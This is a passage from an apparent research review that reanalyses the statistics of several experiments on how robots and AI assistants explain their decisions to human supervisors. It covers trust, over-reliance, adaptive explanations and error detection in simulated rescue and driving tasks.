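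There is nothing wrong with sharing a baseline group, and it saves a lot of work. But the comparisons are then no longer independent pieces of evidence. Suppose each group has *n* people whose scores have variance σ². The average of a group has variance σ²/*n*, and the difference between two averages has variance 2σ²/*n*. Two differences that both use the same baseline average also have a covariance of σ²/*n*, so

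correlation between the two differences = (σ²/*n*) / (2σ²/*n*) = 1/2

If the baseline group happened to trust Brutus unusually little, every other explanation would look better than it is. The standard error of that group's average capacity trust is 0.76 / √20 = 0.17. If the average was too low by that amount, the true difference for Wu's contrastive explanations would be 0.27 rather than 0.44, and the difference for Ibanez's adaptive ones would disappear.

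Capacity trust was higher than in the baseline group with all four explanations for which we know the direction of the difference: adaptive, contrastive, text and general rules. Because the four comparisons share a baseline, there would be a 1 in 5 (20%) chance of this result even if no explanation had any effect, since it would occur whenever the baseline group happened to score lowest of the five. If the comparisons were independent, the chance would be (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

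### Did contrastive explanations raise trust?

Wu's result for capacity trust is the only significant improvement that any of these students reported, but the published *p*-value of 0.029 doesn't fit the design of the study. Wu used "the Wilcoxon test" and reports a statistic of *W* = 142. There are two common tests by that name, a rank-sum test for separate groups and a signed-rank test for paired scores. Wu had separate groups, which call for the rank-sum test. With 20 people in each group and no effect, *W* would average 20 × 20 / 2 = 200, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 20 × 41 / 12) = 37.0. A value of 142 then gives

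*z* = (200 − 142 − 0.5) / 37.0 = 1.56

This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.06 if we test only for a rise in trust (a one-sided test) and 0.12 if we test for a change in either direction (a two-sided test).

The published figure fits the signed-rank test instead. With 19 pairs of unequal scores, *W* would average 95 with a standard deviation of 24.8, so a *W* of 142 gives *z* = 1.89 and a one-sided *p*-value of 0.029. Wu's comparison of the groups' ages also suggests a signed-rank test. It gives *W* = 0, which a rank-sum test produces only when everybody in one group is older than everybody in the other, but these groups were nearly the same age.

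A signed-rank test is meant for paired scores, such as the same person's scores with two different robots. Each of Wu's participants used only one version of Brutus, so the pairs were arbitrary, and listing the participants in a different order could have changed the result.

As a rough check that doesn't depend on the pairing, an ordinary *t*-test on the averages and standard deviations gives *t* = 1.94, with a *p*-value of about 0.06 two-sided or 0.03 one-sided. The effect size *d* is 0.61. So there is weak evidence of higher capacity trust, but the result is significant only if we assume beforehand that trust could not fall.

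Wu expected contrastive explanations to increase both trust and satisfaction, and seems to have tested both only for a rise. Satisfaction fell from 3.89 to 3.59. The reported *p*-value of 0.97 means there was no sign of a rise, but a two-sided test gives about 0.06. The fall in satisfaction has an effect size of 0.62, about the same as the rise in trust. The evidence that contrastive explanations made people less satisfied is therefore about as strong as the evidence that they made people trust Brutus more.

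Wu suggests that people who understood Brutus better may have liked its decisions less. That is possible, but the same people considered Brutus more competent and overrode it less often, and people don't usually treat a robot that way when they dislike its decisions. These participants may instead have found the message too long. Wu added the contrastive explanation to a message that already had a chart, whereas in Winikoff's scenarios it was a shorter alternative to the full explanation.

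### Text or a chart

Pietroianu concludes that text can improve trust and supervision compared with a chart. Average capacity trust was 0.52 points higher with text, a slightly larger difference than Wu's. A *t*-test on the published averages gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.03. The differences in moral trust, satisfaction and disagreement could easily be due to chance.

However, 14 of the 20 people in the text group had a degree, compared with 3 of the 20 in the baseline group. The text group also began with more trust in technology in general (4.08 versus 3.80 on a five-point scale, *p* = 0.0498). People who trust technology more may well give Brutus a higher score whatever its messages look like. Pietroianu acknowledges both differences and considered a regression analysis to adjust for them, but ran out of time.

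The students also interpreted the disagreement rate in opposite ways. People who read text intervened 1.10 times on average, compared with 0.80 in the baseline group, which Pietroianu takes as a sign that they were more engaged. People who received contrastive explanations intervened less than the baseline group, which Wu takes as a possible sign that they understood Brutus better. Neither difference was significant. At least half of the people in both the text and baseline groups never intervened, and Brutus gave supervisors almost nothing to correct.

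### Explaining what is at stake

The experiment by Verhagen and colleagues is stronger in three ways. It had 72 participants, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and one of the robots gave supervisors something to correct.

Each participant supervised both the robot with a threshold of 3.5 and the more autonomous one with a threshold of 5.0, and received the same type of explanation from each. A third of the participants received only a basic message, a third received the message with a chart of feature contributions, and a third received it with the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The researchers wrote these consequences in advance rather than generating them from the robot's formula.

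The table lists the main tests. *F* measures the differences between conditions relative to the variation expected by chance, so larger values are stronger evidence of an effect.

| Measure | Effect of explanation type | Effect of robot autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | *F* = 1.39, *p* = 0.25 | *F* = 0.89, *p* = 0.34 |
| Moral trust | *F* = 1.36, *p* = 0.26 | *F* = 9.32, *p* < 0.005 |
| Agreement rate, from the log | *F* = 3.81, *p* < 0.05 | *F* = 28.63, *p* < 0.0001 |
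| Agreement, from the questionnaire | *F* = 0.23, not significant | *F* = 7.64, *p* < 0.01 |
| Control score | *F* = 1.76, *p* = 0.17 | *F* = 4.98, *p* < 0.05 |

Verhagen and colleagues found no evidence for their prediction that people would trust the more autonomous robot less when it explained consequences. But people who read about consequences left fewer of the robot's allocations unchanged than people who saw the chart (*F* = 6.07) or only the basic message (*F* = 5.88; *p* < 0.05 for both), mainly because they took more decisions themselves. In the questionnaire, they still agreed with the robot's allocations about as much as the others did.

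The effect was small. A separate test looked at whether people kept the allocation, took the decision themselves or gave it to the robot. The strength of association with explanation type was 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. The *p*-value was below 0.0001, but this exaggerates the evidence. The published figures imply that the test treated about 1,900 decisions as independent, although 72 people made about 26 each. One person's decisions are related, because someone who likes to be in charge will take back many of them whatever the explanation. The comparison of agreement rates doesn't have this problem, and its result was only moderately strong.

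Some evidence suggests that people took back the right decisions. With the more autonomous robot, people who read about consequences took back more decisions once the moral sensitivity exceeded 4.1, which is almost exactly the yardstick's threshold for a human to take over. The other two groups showed no such increase. But Verhagen and colleagues saw this pattern in a graph and did not test it separately. Each point in the graph represents 25 decisions on average, but some represent only 12, so a single decision can change the result by 8 percentage points. People who read about consequences also took back slightly more decisions at most lower levels of sensitivity, where the robot could have kept them.

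Supervisors still missed most of the errors. Across all three types of explanation, they took back an average of 27% of the decisions that the more autonomous robot should have handed over. Supervisors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

Explaining consequences did not significantly improve the control score, perhaps because only the lowest of its five components counts. How well people corrected the robot's allocations was the lowest component in 4% of cases when people read about consequences, 10% with the chart and 16% with the basic message. But exertion of control, which includes feeling able to keep up, was the lowest in 24% of cases with consequences and about 16–17% with the other two. People who read about consequences may have corrected the robot better but found the task more demanding, and these effects could cancel out in the score.

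Verhagen and colleagues argue that reading about consequences reminds people of their moral responsibility. In their interviews, people who had read about consequences cited control or responsibility five times as a reason for taking a decision back. People who had seen the chart cited them four times, and people with only the basic message never did. These numbers are tiny, but the chart seems to have prompted thoughts of responsibility nearly as often as the consequences did, without leading to more interventions.

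### Giving the robot less autonomy

Changing the robot's autonomy had clearer effects than changing its explanations. Moral trust averaged 5.81 for the less autonomous robot and 5.44 for the more autonomous one, and control scores were 51% and 47%. People also agreed more often with the less autonomous robot. Good supervision would produce some of that difference in agreement, because the more autonomous robot kept decisions that people were supposed to take back.

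Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer to be more involved, but people's stated preferences are weaker evidence for this than their behaviour. Of the 38 people (53%) who noticed that the robots differed in autonomy, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. If people were equally likely to prefer either robot, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would occur about 8% of the time.

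These experiments suggest that the content of an adaptive explanation may matter more than its length or format. Neither shortening the message nor hiding the chart had a detectable effect on how often people intervened. Describing the consequences gave supervisors a different kind of information, about what could happen to the people in the building. Verhagen and colleagues showed the consequences with every decision, although they seemed to matter most for decisions with a sensitivity above 4.1. A robot could show them only for those decisions so that supervisors had less to read, but if it rated a decision's sensitivity too low, it would also leave out the warning.

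## Does fitting explanations to the supervisor or the situation help?

Three search-and-rescue experiments at Delft tested robots that changed their explanations to suit the situation or the person. One compared adaptive explanations with fixed ones and found almost no difference. The other two compared adaptive explanations with random ones. The adaptive ones raised trust or satisfaction, but they never improved the team's performance, and in one group they made it worse.

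Of the three experiments, only the firefighting one gave people a purely supervisory job. In the other two, participants did search and rescue alongside the robot. They still had to keep track of the robot and decide when to rely on it, so these results are relevant to supervision, but less directly.

### Giving each reason only once

In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, 72 people searched a simulated disaster site with a robot called RescueBot. They had ten minutes to bring eight victims to safety in a set order. Everyone did the task twice. In one version, the person and the robot each had four victims to collect. In the other, they shared all eight, and RescueBot needed help because it couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls.

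Each person worked with one of four versions of RescueBot, so there were 18 people per group. The silent robot only asked for help when it needed it. The transparent robot reported what it knew, did and decided, without reasons. The explaining robot added a reason every time. The adaptive robot could send the same 14 kinds of message as the explaining robot, but with three rules:

- After giving the reason for a message once, it left the reason out of later messages of that kind.
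- It made an exception for messages about where it was going, which always included the reason, such as picking up a particular victim.
- Once less than five minutes remained, it stopped announcing that it was searching a whole area or carrying a victim to safety.

For example, the first time RescueBot searched an area, it said it was searching the whole area because it could only sense victims at close range. The next time, it said only that it was searching the area. In the last five minutes, it searched without saying so. Like Ibanez's version of Brutus, it adapted its explanations to what it had already said, and also to the time left, but not to the person.

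The transparent and explaining robots are both fixed baselines, but one gives less detail than the other. The table gives trust, reliance and team performance as relative effects. A relative effect is the chance that a random score from one group is higher than a random score from all the groups combined, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is average.

| Measure | Silent | Transparent | Explaining | Adaptive |
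|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Reliance | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Team performance | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Situation awareness, separate victims | 18% | 42% | 47% | 44% |
| Situation awareness, shared victims | 56% | 59% | 71% | 69% |
| Workload, separate victims (0 to 100) | 39.4 | 34.6 | 30.2 | 33.9 |
| Workload, shared victims (0 to 100) | 44.6 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 36.7 |

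People trusted all three talking robots significantly more than the silent one, but trust didn't differ significantly among the three. Communication style had no significant effect on workload or team performance.

The workload result removes one of the main reasons for adapting explanations, because shortening them can't reduce workload much if full explanations don't burden people. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that a robot may not need to adapt to workload in this kind of task. But their explanations were short, usually a single clause, and people could have guessed most of the content of some of them, such as that RescueBot was picking up a victim because the victim had to go to the drop zone.

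Quizzes about the robot, mostly with five options per question, measured situation awareness. With separate victims, people with the silent robot scored about as well as they would have by guessing, and people with any of the three talking robots scored higher. With shared victims, only people with the explaining robot scored significantly higher than those with the silent one. However, the adaptive robot's average was only two points below the explaining robot's, and its comparison with the silent robot has a corrected *p*-value of about 0.08 when calculated from the published averages, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result is therefore weak evidence that a robot should keep repeating its reasons.

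The questions may explain why giving a reason once worked nearly as well as repeating it. With shared victims, two of the eight questions were about which victims RescueBot couldn't carry and which it couldn't identify. Both the explaining and the adaptive robot gave these limits as reasons when they asked for help. The limits never changed, so people needed to learn them only once. Leaving out a reason that changes from one decision to the next, such as a sensor reading, would be much riskier.

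The adaptive robot differed significantly from a fixed baseline only on reliance, measured as the share of the victims the person found first that RescueBot then rescued. People relied on the adaptive robot more than on the transparent one, but not significantly more than on the explaining one. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people were happier to leave a victim to RescueBot when it told them it was on its way to pick that victim up. The adaptive robot never dropped this reason, so the result seems to show the benefit of continuing to give it.

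More reliance wasn't necessarily better either. RescueBot carried out its rescues correctly but moved more slowly than the person, so leaving a victim to it was a way of dividing the work. The experiment can't show whether adapting the explanations affects over-reliance, because the robot made no wrong decisions that people could accept.

People also reported understanding the talking robots better than the silent one, and again the talking robots didn't differ significantly from one another. (The test seems to count each person twice, because its average rank of 72.5 fits 144 scores, but only 72 people filled in the questionnaire, once each. The difference from the silent robot remains significant after correcting for this.) Trust didn't significantly predict how well a team performed, but situation awareness did, and more strongly when the person and the robot shared their victims.

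With 18 people per group, a comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large (an effect size *d* of about 0.96). The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate difference, in either direction, between the adaptive robot and the explaining one. But the adaptive robot used fewer words, and its averages were close to the explaining robot's on nearly every measure.

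### Fitting the type of explanation to a team leader

Kap (2022), in *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, changed the type of explanation instead of the amount. The person acted as a supervisor, leading the team from outside the disaster area while a robot searched it. Kap first ran a pre-study to find out which types of explanation suit a team leader, so that the robot could give those.

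Kap emailed the teams of Lowland Rescue, a British organisation of volunteer searchers. Nobody had replied after three weeks, so Kap also invited people without rescue experience, and 21 people took part. They read nine scenarios in which a robot found a survivor, an entrance or an area it hadn't yet assessed, and then acted alone, gave advice or asked for it. For each scenario, they ranked five types of explanation: feature contributions (simplified to naming one feature that mattered), confidence, contrastive, counterfactual and goal-based (naming the goal that the action served). Kap's contrastive explanations gave a reason for choosing one option over another, and only the counterfactual ones described what would have had to differ.

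Participants ranked the explanations first as if they were the team leader, then as if they had the robot's role. As team leaders, they ranked feature contributions highest on average, regardless of whether the robot had found a survivor, an entrance or an area, and whether it acted alone, gave advice or asked for advice. Their rankings didn't differ significantly between the two roles.

The pre-study gave Kap almost no basis for adapting the explanations. The same type ranked highest in every situation, and there was no sign that it suited leaders in particular. Kap recognised that using one type throughout wouldn't count as adapting, so the robot alternated between the two highest-ranked types for each situation. It gave feature contributions or a contrastive explanation when it acted alone, and feature contributions or its confidence when it gave or asked for advice. The explanations therefore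 varied with the situation, but not with the team leader.

In the main experiment, 46 students and recent graduates each led a search for 21 survivors: seven healthy, seven critically injured and seven stuck. They decided, for example, whether the search robot should free a stuck survivor at once or leave the job for later. Afterwards, they put the remaining jobs in order for a rescue robot. Half of the leaders had the adaptive robot, and half had one that chose its type of explanation at random.

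| Measure | Random | Adaptive | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | 0.016 |
| Understandability (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.99 | 0.006 |
| Explanation satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.07 | 5.87 | 0.046 |
| Robot seems aware of the user (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.7 | 0.003 |
| Situation awareness (0 to 100) | 82.1 | 83.9 | 0.46 |
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% | 0.43 |

Leaders with the adaptive robot trusted it more, found it easier to understand and were more satisfied with its explanations. The effect sizes for trust (0.74) and understandability (0.87) were fairly large. But these leaders didn't know significantly more about what the robot was doing or save significantly more survivors.

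The adaptive robot may have been rated better because it used only the explanation types ranked highest in the pre-study, not because it adapted. If the random robot used all five types equally often, 40% of its explanations were goal-based or counterfactual, which the adaptive robot never used. Comparing the adaptive robot with a fixed robot that gave only feature contributions would have tested whether alternating between types helped. Judging by the pre-study, leaders would probably have liked the fixed robot just as much.

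The adaptive and random robots also gave different mixes of information. If the adaptive robot used its two message types equally often, it stated its confidence in half of the messages that gave or asked for advice, while the random robot did so in a fifth. When Kap asked people what had influenced their decisions, they most often mentioned how certain the robot was, so leaders may have preferred the adaptive robot simply because it stated its confidence more often.

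Leaders also thought the adaptive robot was more aware of them, even though neither robot had a user model. Researchers therefore can't rely on people's impressions to tell whether a robot has adapted to them.

However, leaders with the adaptive robot followed its advice less often than those with the random robot, an average of 4.70 times compared with 6.17 (*p* = 0.038). Kap's medians show the opposite, 6 for the adaptive group and 5 for the random group, but they were probably swapped. With 23 people per group, the test statistic would average 264.5 if there were no difference. It was below that on the measures where the adaptive group scored higher, so the value of 358 for following advice is consistent with the adaptive group scoring lower, as the averages show.

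So the leaders who trusted the robot more seem to have followed its advice less. They also chose less often to have the robot skip a job such as clearing an entrance (7.65 times, compared with 9.30). They may have understood the advice well enough to see when to reject it, or they may have preferred to act at once. Kap doesn't separate good advice from bad, so we can't tell from these results which group supervised better.

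### How a robot estimates trust, performance and workload

Kap's robot treated every leader the same. In 2023, Verhagen and colleagues tested four versions of RescueBot. Three kept a user model and adjusted how much they explained to suit the person, and the fourth was a random baseline.

The 60 participants, 15 per version, had eight minutes to rescue victims from a site full of obstacles. A critically injured victim was worth six points and a mildly injured one three, up to a maximum of 36. Whenever RescueBot found a victim or an obstacle, it suggested what to do, and the person decided. It could add up to three pieces of reasoning, which came from asking nine people what they would do in the same situations and why:

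1. its confidence, such as that eight of the nine would decide the same;
2. the feature that mattered most, such as the distance between the person and the robot;
3. a counterfactual explanation about the alternative.

The confidence figure therefore measures how much a small group of people agreed, not how likely the suggestion was to be right.

Each version of RescueBot with a user model estimated something different about the person:

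| Estimate | Based on | More reasoning when |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Suggestions the person followed or rejected | Trust falls |
| Performance | Actual score compared with predicted score | Performance falls |
| Workload | Recent activity, current action and time | Workload falls |

Three bachelor's theses from 2022 describe how these models worked. In *Tailoring User-Aware Agent Explanations to Properly Align Human Trust*, Vogel (2022) represented trust as a number between 0 and 1. This number rose when the person followed a suggestion and fell by more when they ignored one. It changed less when RescueBot had little confidence in the suggestion, since ignoring doubtful advice is a weaker sign of distrust. To use invented numbers, if following a suggestion added 0.05 and ignoring one made with equal confidence subtracted 0.10, a person would have to follow two suggestions to make up for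 ignoring one.

Vogel divided the trust scale into four equal levels. At the highest, RescueBot gave only its suggestion, and each lower level added one piece of reasoning. Everyone started with the suggestion, its confidence and the main feature. The model couldn't distinguish distrust from a reasonable disagreement or a missed message, so someone who ignored suggestions because they had no time to read them would get longer messages.

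Lei (2022), in *Using Human Workload to Adjust Agent Explanations in Human-agent Teamwork*, combined four quantities, each between 0 and 1, into an estimate of workload:

cognitive load = 0.2 × time occupied + 0.8 × task switching

affective load = 0.5 × severity + 0.5 × time pressure

workload = 0.5 × cognitive load + 0.5 × affective load

Time occupied is the share of a minute that the person spends working. It has a low weight because RescueBot could only observe the person when they were nearby. Task switching reflects how many tasks the person has taken on in a given time. Severity is 1/3 while the person is walking, 2/3 while they are removing an obstacle and 1 while they are handling a victim. Time pressure rises steadily during the task and drops by 0.1 whenever the team rescues a critically injured victim.

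Suppose someone is carrying a victim halfway through the task, with time occupied at 0.6, task switching at 0.5, time pressure at 0.5 and severity at 1. Cognitive load is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52, affective load is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and workload is about 0.64. When workload is between 0.50 and 0.75, RescueBot gives its suggestion and its confidence. If the person puts the victim down and walks away, severity falls to 1/3 and workload to about 0.47, so RescueBot adds the main feature to its next suggestion, even though the person may be thinking just as hard about where to go next.

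This model's workload estimate depends partly on how much time has passed. A rise in time pressure from 0 to 1 adds 0.25 to the estimate, the width of one of the four explanation levels. People who rescue no critically injured victims will therefore get shorter explanations towards the end, even if nothing else about their work changes.

The version that tracked performance compared the team's score with the score RescueBot had predicted for that point in the task. Besides changing the amount of reasoning, it could add motivational remarks, predicted outcomes, reminders and tips, according to Parlar (2022) in *Tailoring Agent Explanations According to Human Performance on Human-AI Teamwork*. Any effect of this version could therefore come from the extra material as well as the adaptation.

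The performance and workload rules can conflict, because a person with too much to do will often score badly. RescueBot would give that person longer explanations if it tracked performance and shorter ones if it tracked workload.

### More trust, but one lower score

Of the comparisons between the adaptive versions and the random baseline, Verhagen and colleagues report four significant differences:

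- People whose explanations adapted to their trust trusted RescueBot more (*p* = 0.041). In 72% of the possible pairs of one person from each group, the person with adaptive explanations reported more trust.
- People whose explanations adapted to their workload also trusted it more, by 3.77 to 3.43 on a five-point scale (*p* = 0.028, *d* = 0.84).
- People whose explanations adapted to their performance were more satisfied with them, by 4.23 to 3.74 (*p* = 0.006, *d* = 1.08).
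- The same people scored fewer points, 19.2 compared with 25.0 (*p* = 0.025, *d* = 0.86).

The drop of 5.8 points is almost the value of one critically injured victim. Verhagen and colleagues think the extra reading caused it. The weakest performers received the most reasoning and probably fell further behind while reading it. This could create a vicious circle in which a low score leads to longer messages, which leave less time to raise the score.

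A rough calculation suggests that extra reading time could explain the 5.8-point lower score. At the baseline group's average pace of 25 points in 480 seconds, earning 5.8 points takes about 111 seconds. If RescueBot made one suggestion for each of the site's 8 victims and 12 obstacles, each suggestion would have to take about 5.6 seconds longer than in the baseline group. That is enough time to read 22 words at 240 words a minute, roughly the length of an extra reason and a tip. But the researchers didn't report reading times, and distracting tips could have lowered the score in other ways.

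The satisfaction scale may be biased towards long explanations, which could explain this group's higher satisfaction. People can appreciate detailed help even when it slows them down, so a robot that adjusted its explanations to maximise satisfaction might well make the team perform worse.

People may have trusted the adaptive robot more only because the random explanations it was compared with were poor. Lei similarly suggests that people may have preferred the workload version because it followed a consistent principle. But an adaptive robot that does worse than one giving random explanations would probably also do worse than one giving well-chosen fixed explanations.

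The four significant results also need caution because they come from 15 comparisons, which test three adaptive versions against the baseline on five measures (score, task completeness, trust, workload and satisfaction). If adapting had no effect, an average of 0.75 of these comparisons would still be significant at the 0.05 level. Four is more than that, but all 15 share one baseline group, so an unusual baseline could produce several significant results at once. None of the four would be significant after the strictest common correction for multiple comparisons, which requires *p* to be below 0.0033.

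### The same people in four reports

The bachelor's theses almost certainly describe the same participants as the 2023 paper and so are not independent evidence for or against its results. Lei and the 2023 paper both report an average score of 25.00 (standard deviation 6.58) in the baseline group and average trust of 3.77 (standard deviation 0.38) in the workload group. Their baseline averages for trust and satisfaction differ by only 0.03 and 0.01, which could come from a small correction to the data.

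Vogel reports that the baseline group's average score was 2.636 points higher than the average with trust-based explanations, but doesn't give the baseline average itself. Because every score is a multiple of three, and the baseline group had 15 people and the other 11, this difference is possible only if the baseline average was 22, 25, 28 or another number in that series, so an average of 25 is possible. Like the 2023 paper, *The Impact of Tailoring Agent Explanations According to Human Performance* (Parlar, 2022) found higher satisfaction and worse collaborative performance, with no clear gain in trust.

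The group sizes are also consistent with the 2023 paper, which has 60 participants. The theses describe 15 people in each of the baseline, workload and performance groups and 11 in the trust group, for a total of 56. Vogel had planned to include four more people in the trust group, which would have brought the total to 60.

These four people may have changed one of the main results. With 11 people in the trust group, Vogel found that they trusted RescueBot 0.25 points more than the baseline group did, which was not significant (*p* = 0.34). With 15 people and a different test, the 2023 paper found a significant difference (*p* = 0.041). Vogel had always planned for 15, so the extra four need not have been added to reach significance. But the result is fragile if four more people can change it this much.

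Lei's thesis reports a result that the 2023 paper leaves out. People whose explanations adapted to their workload ignored 16% of RescueBot's suggestions, compared with 29% in the baseline group (*p* = 0.02). But they scored no better (24.2 points compared with 25.0). The suggestions were based on nine people's judgements, with no standard for which were right, so following more of them wasn't necessarily an improvement. Vogel found no difference in how many suggestions people ignored when explanations adapted to trust.

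### Did the robot's estimates measure anything?

A robot can adapt to someone's trust only if it can estimate that trust accurately. Vogel compared the model's average trust estimate for each of the 26 participants with the trust they reported afterwards. The correlation was only 0.19, which isn't statistically significant. The number of suggestions people ignored, which drove the estimate, had almost no correlation with reported trust (−0.09). Lei found a correlation of −0.1 between estimated and reported workload.

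These correlations are imprecise because so few people took part. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.54 for Vogel's and from about −0.58 to 0.43 for Lei's, which is based on 15 people, so the models could still be moderately accurate. People also filled in the questionnaires at the end, while the estimates were averages over eight minutes. And if explanations restored trust whenever it fell, this would weaken the link between how often people had ignored suggestions and how much they trusted RescueBot at the end.

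Even so, there is no good evidence that either model accurately estimated the supervisor's trust or workload. If they didn't, the adaptive versions changed the amount of explanation for unrelated reasons, and their advantage over random explanations must have come from something other than fitting the supervisor. The two versions that raised trust used quite different estimates, as we would expect if avoiding constant random changes helped more than the estimates did. The experiment couldn't test this because it had no version with a fixed amount of explanation.

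It is also uncertain how many people read the explanations. Most participants told Vogel afterwards that they hadn't noticed the suggestions changing over time, in either the adaptive or the random version. Many said they only looked at the available actions and decided by intuition, which they blamed on time pressure and the effort of learning the task. A more accurate user model wouldn't help people who skip the explanation, but explaining at better times might.

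### Letting people's questions set the level of detail

A robot could wait for people to ask instead of guessing what they need. Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, tried this with a robot arm that sorted cubes onto two shelves by reading a code on each cube. They introduced two problems. The person had to swap a cube if its code was missing from the robot's database, and move a cube if it was out of the robot's reach.

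The robot had four levels of explanation, since each message could be brief or precise and could include a justification or not. It always began at the lowest level, announcing only that an error had occurred. The person could then continue or type a question. If they asked what was wrong, the robot described the problem precisely. If they asked why, it gave a justification with either a brief or a precise message, depending on which of two dialogues it was using.

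This is a borderline case of adaptation. People control how much explanation they get, as they did with the button for showing Brutus's chart, but the robot also interprets the question and chooses a matching level of explanation. A question about what went wrong is a more direct sign of what someone needs to know than an ignored suggestion. Letting people ask also takes little time from those who already understand the problem.

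Kumar and Edan tested the dialogues with ten people. Five solved the problem with the dialogue that gave brief justifications, and eight with the one that gave precise justifications. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it were real, it would support more detailed explanations rather than adaptive ones, since both dialogues responded to questions and differed only in how fully they answered "why".

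The study included no fixed explanation and didn't measure trust. An obvious comparison would be with a robot that immediately says what is wrong, why, and what to do about it. For the out-of-reach cube, this would take only two or three sentences, and a person who read them wouldn't need to ask anything. The dialogue may be answering questions that people have only because the robot's first message reports an error without explaining it.

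Like the button, questions help only people who already suspect a problem. People knew when to ask because the arm announced its errors, but a robot can't announce an error it hasn't detected.

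## Does choosing the explanation format for each person reduce mistakes?

A robot can track which explanations a person does well with instead of waiting for questions. Silva and colleagues (2024) tested this with the assistant in their simulated self-driving car. People accepted wrong advice less often when the assistant chose each explanation's format by weighing both their mistakes and their preferences than when it chose at random or followed their preferences alone. But there was no sign that this worked better than always using sentences.

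### A car with an unreliable assistant

Participants directed the car through a city laid out as a seven-by-seven grid. The car stopped at every junction to ask which way to go. A small map showed the car and its destination, but not the crashes and construction sites that blocked some of the roads. The assistant had the locations of these obstacles, so it suggested a direction and explained why.

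About 30% of the assistant's suggestions were wrong. Explanations for correct suggestions gave reasons related to the route, such as a crash ahead. Explanations for wrong suggestions always contained a clue to the mistake, because they relied on an irrelevant factor such as the weather, the radio or rush-hour traffic. For these wrong suggestions, the text explanation named the irrelevant factor, the image explanation highlighted the sky, and the decision tree included the factor in its highlighted path.

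The researchers told participants about these clues beforehand, and explained that a wrong suggestion was always the opposite of the correct one. If the assistant wrongly suggested left, the correct answer was right. When the correct answer was straight on, the software removed one of the turns to leave two options. Someone who spotted every clue could therefore avoid every mistake.

The main measure was over-reliance, defined simply as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. This depends on more than how well they understood the explanations. Silva and colleagues noticed that people sometimes recognised a wrong suggestion but followed it anyway, because it pointed towards the destination and they hoped it would work this time. A clearer explanation would do little to prevent such mistakes.

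### Sentences, images and trees

In the first study, 30 people completed nine trips, three with each format. They ranked sentences first, images second and trees last, and all three differences were significant. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with images (*p* = 0.002). Trees didn't differ significantly from either format on this measure, but people took longer to decide with them.

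The proportion of mistakes that were consecutive was lowest with trees. Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree helped people see what they had missed and correct themselves straight away. However, a low proportion doesn't necessarily mean few mistakes. Someone who makes only two mistakes, one right after the other, does worse on this measure than someone who makes eight that are well spread out.

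Silva and colleagues report no separate result for under-reliance, so it is unclear whether any of the formats led people to reject correct advice more often.

Sentences may also have had an unfair advantage because there were only six of them, and a few participants said it was easier to memorise the correct explanations than to apply the rule. For the second study, Silva and colleagues increased the number of sentences to 47 and made the trees and images more complex. In a pilot with 12 people, the pattern of results did not change significantly, but the pilot was too small to confirm that sentences were still the best format.

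### Liking a format and doing well with it

*The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023) reported early results from 17 people. Different people seemed to do best with different formats, which must be true for adaptation to help. Five did best with a format other than sentences, and several did worst with the format they liked most. Tambwekar and colleagues concluded that personalisation is crucial.

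But luck could produce a similar pattern. Suppose that everyone accepts 10% of wrong suggestions with sentences and 20% with images or trees, and that each person gets six wrong suggestions in each format. Sentences would then be best for everyone, yet about 26% of people would by chance accept fewer wrong suggestions with images or with trees than with sentences. That is close to the five in 17 (29%) in the early results. Neither paper tests whether people differed more than they would by chance.

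The full study of 30 people found no sign that people did best with the format they preferred. In an online experiment reported in Tambwekar (2023), *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, 231 people predicted what a simulated car on a motorway would do next, before and after seeing an explanation of its rules. Their preferences were misleading, because they rated text as more usable but predicted the car's behaviour better with a decision tree. Tambwekar (2024), *Human-Centered Specification and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Interactions*, a doctoral dissertation, puts the tree's advantage over a simplified text at about 1.3 questions out of four.

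The dissertation also contains better evidence that people differ. The tree's advantage over the simplified text was smaller for people with less experience of computer science. This would justify adapting the format only if the text was better than the tree for some of them. Otherwise, a robot could show everyone the tree. The result also concerns predicting what a car will do, which is different from noticing when it is wrong.

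### How the assistant chose a format

The assistant kept two tallies for each format. One recorded whether the person turned the right way after seeing that format. The other recorded whether they said they wanted more explanations like it. The assistant turned each tally into a score:

*v* = −(*n* × *t* / *p*) / *k*

Here *n* is the number of negative results for the format (wrong turns, or answers of "no"), *p* is the number of positive ones, *t* is the total, and *k* is the number of formats with at least one negative result. The softmax function then converts the three scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three.

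Suppose someone has used each format at 10 junctions and made 1 mistake with sentences, 4 with images and 2 with trees:

| Format | Mistakes | *n* × *t* / *p* | *v* | *e*^*v* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1 | 1.11 | −0.37 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Images | 4 | 6.67 | −2.22 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Trees | 2 | 2.50 | −0.83 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

The assistant will probably show a sentence next, but it will still sometimes use the other formats. Dividing by *k* makes it more cautious. Without that step, the probabilities would be 0.80, 0.00 and 0.20.

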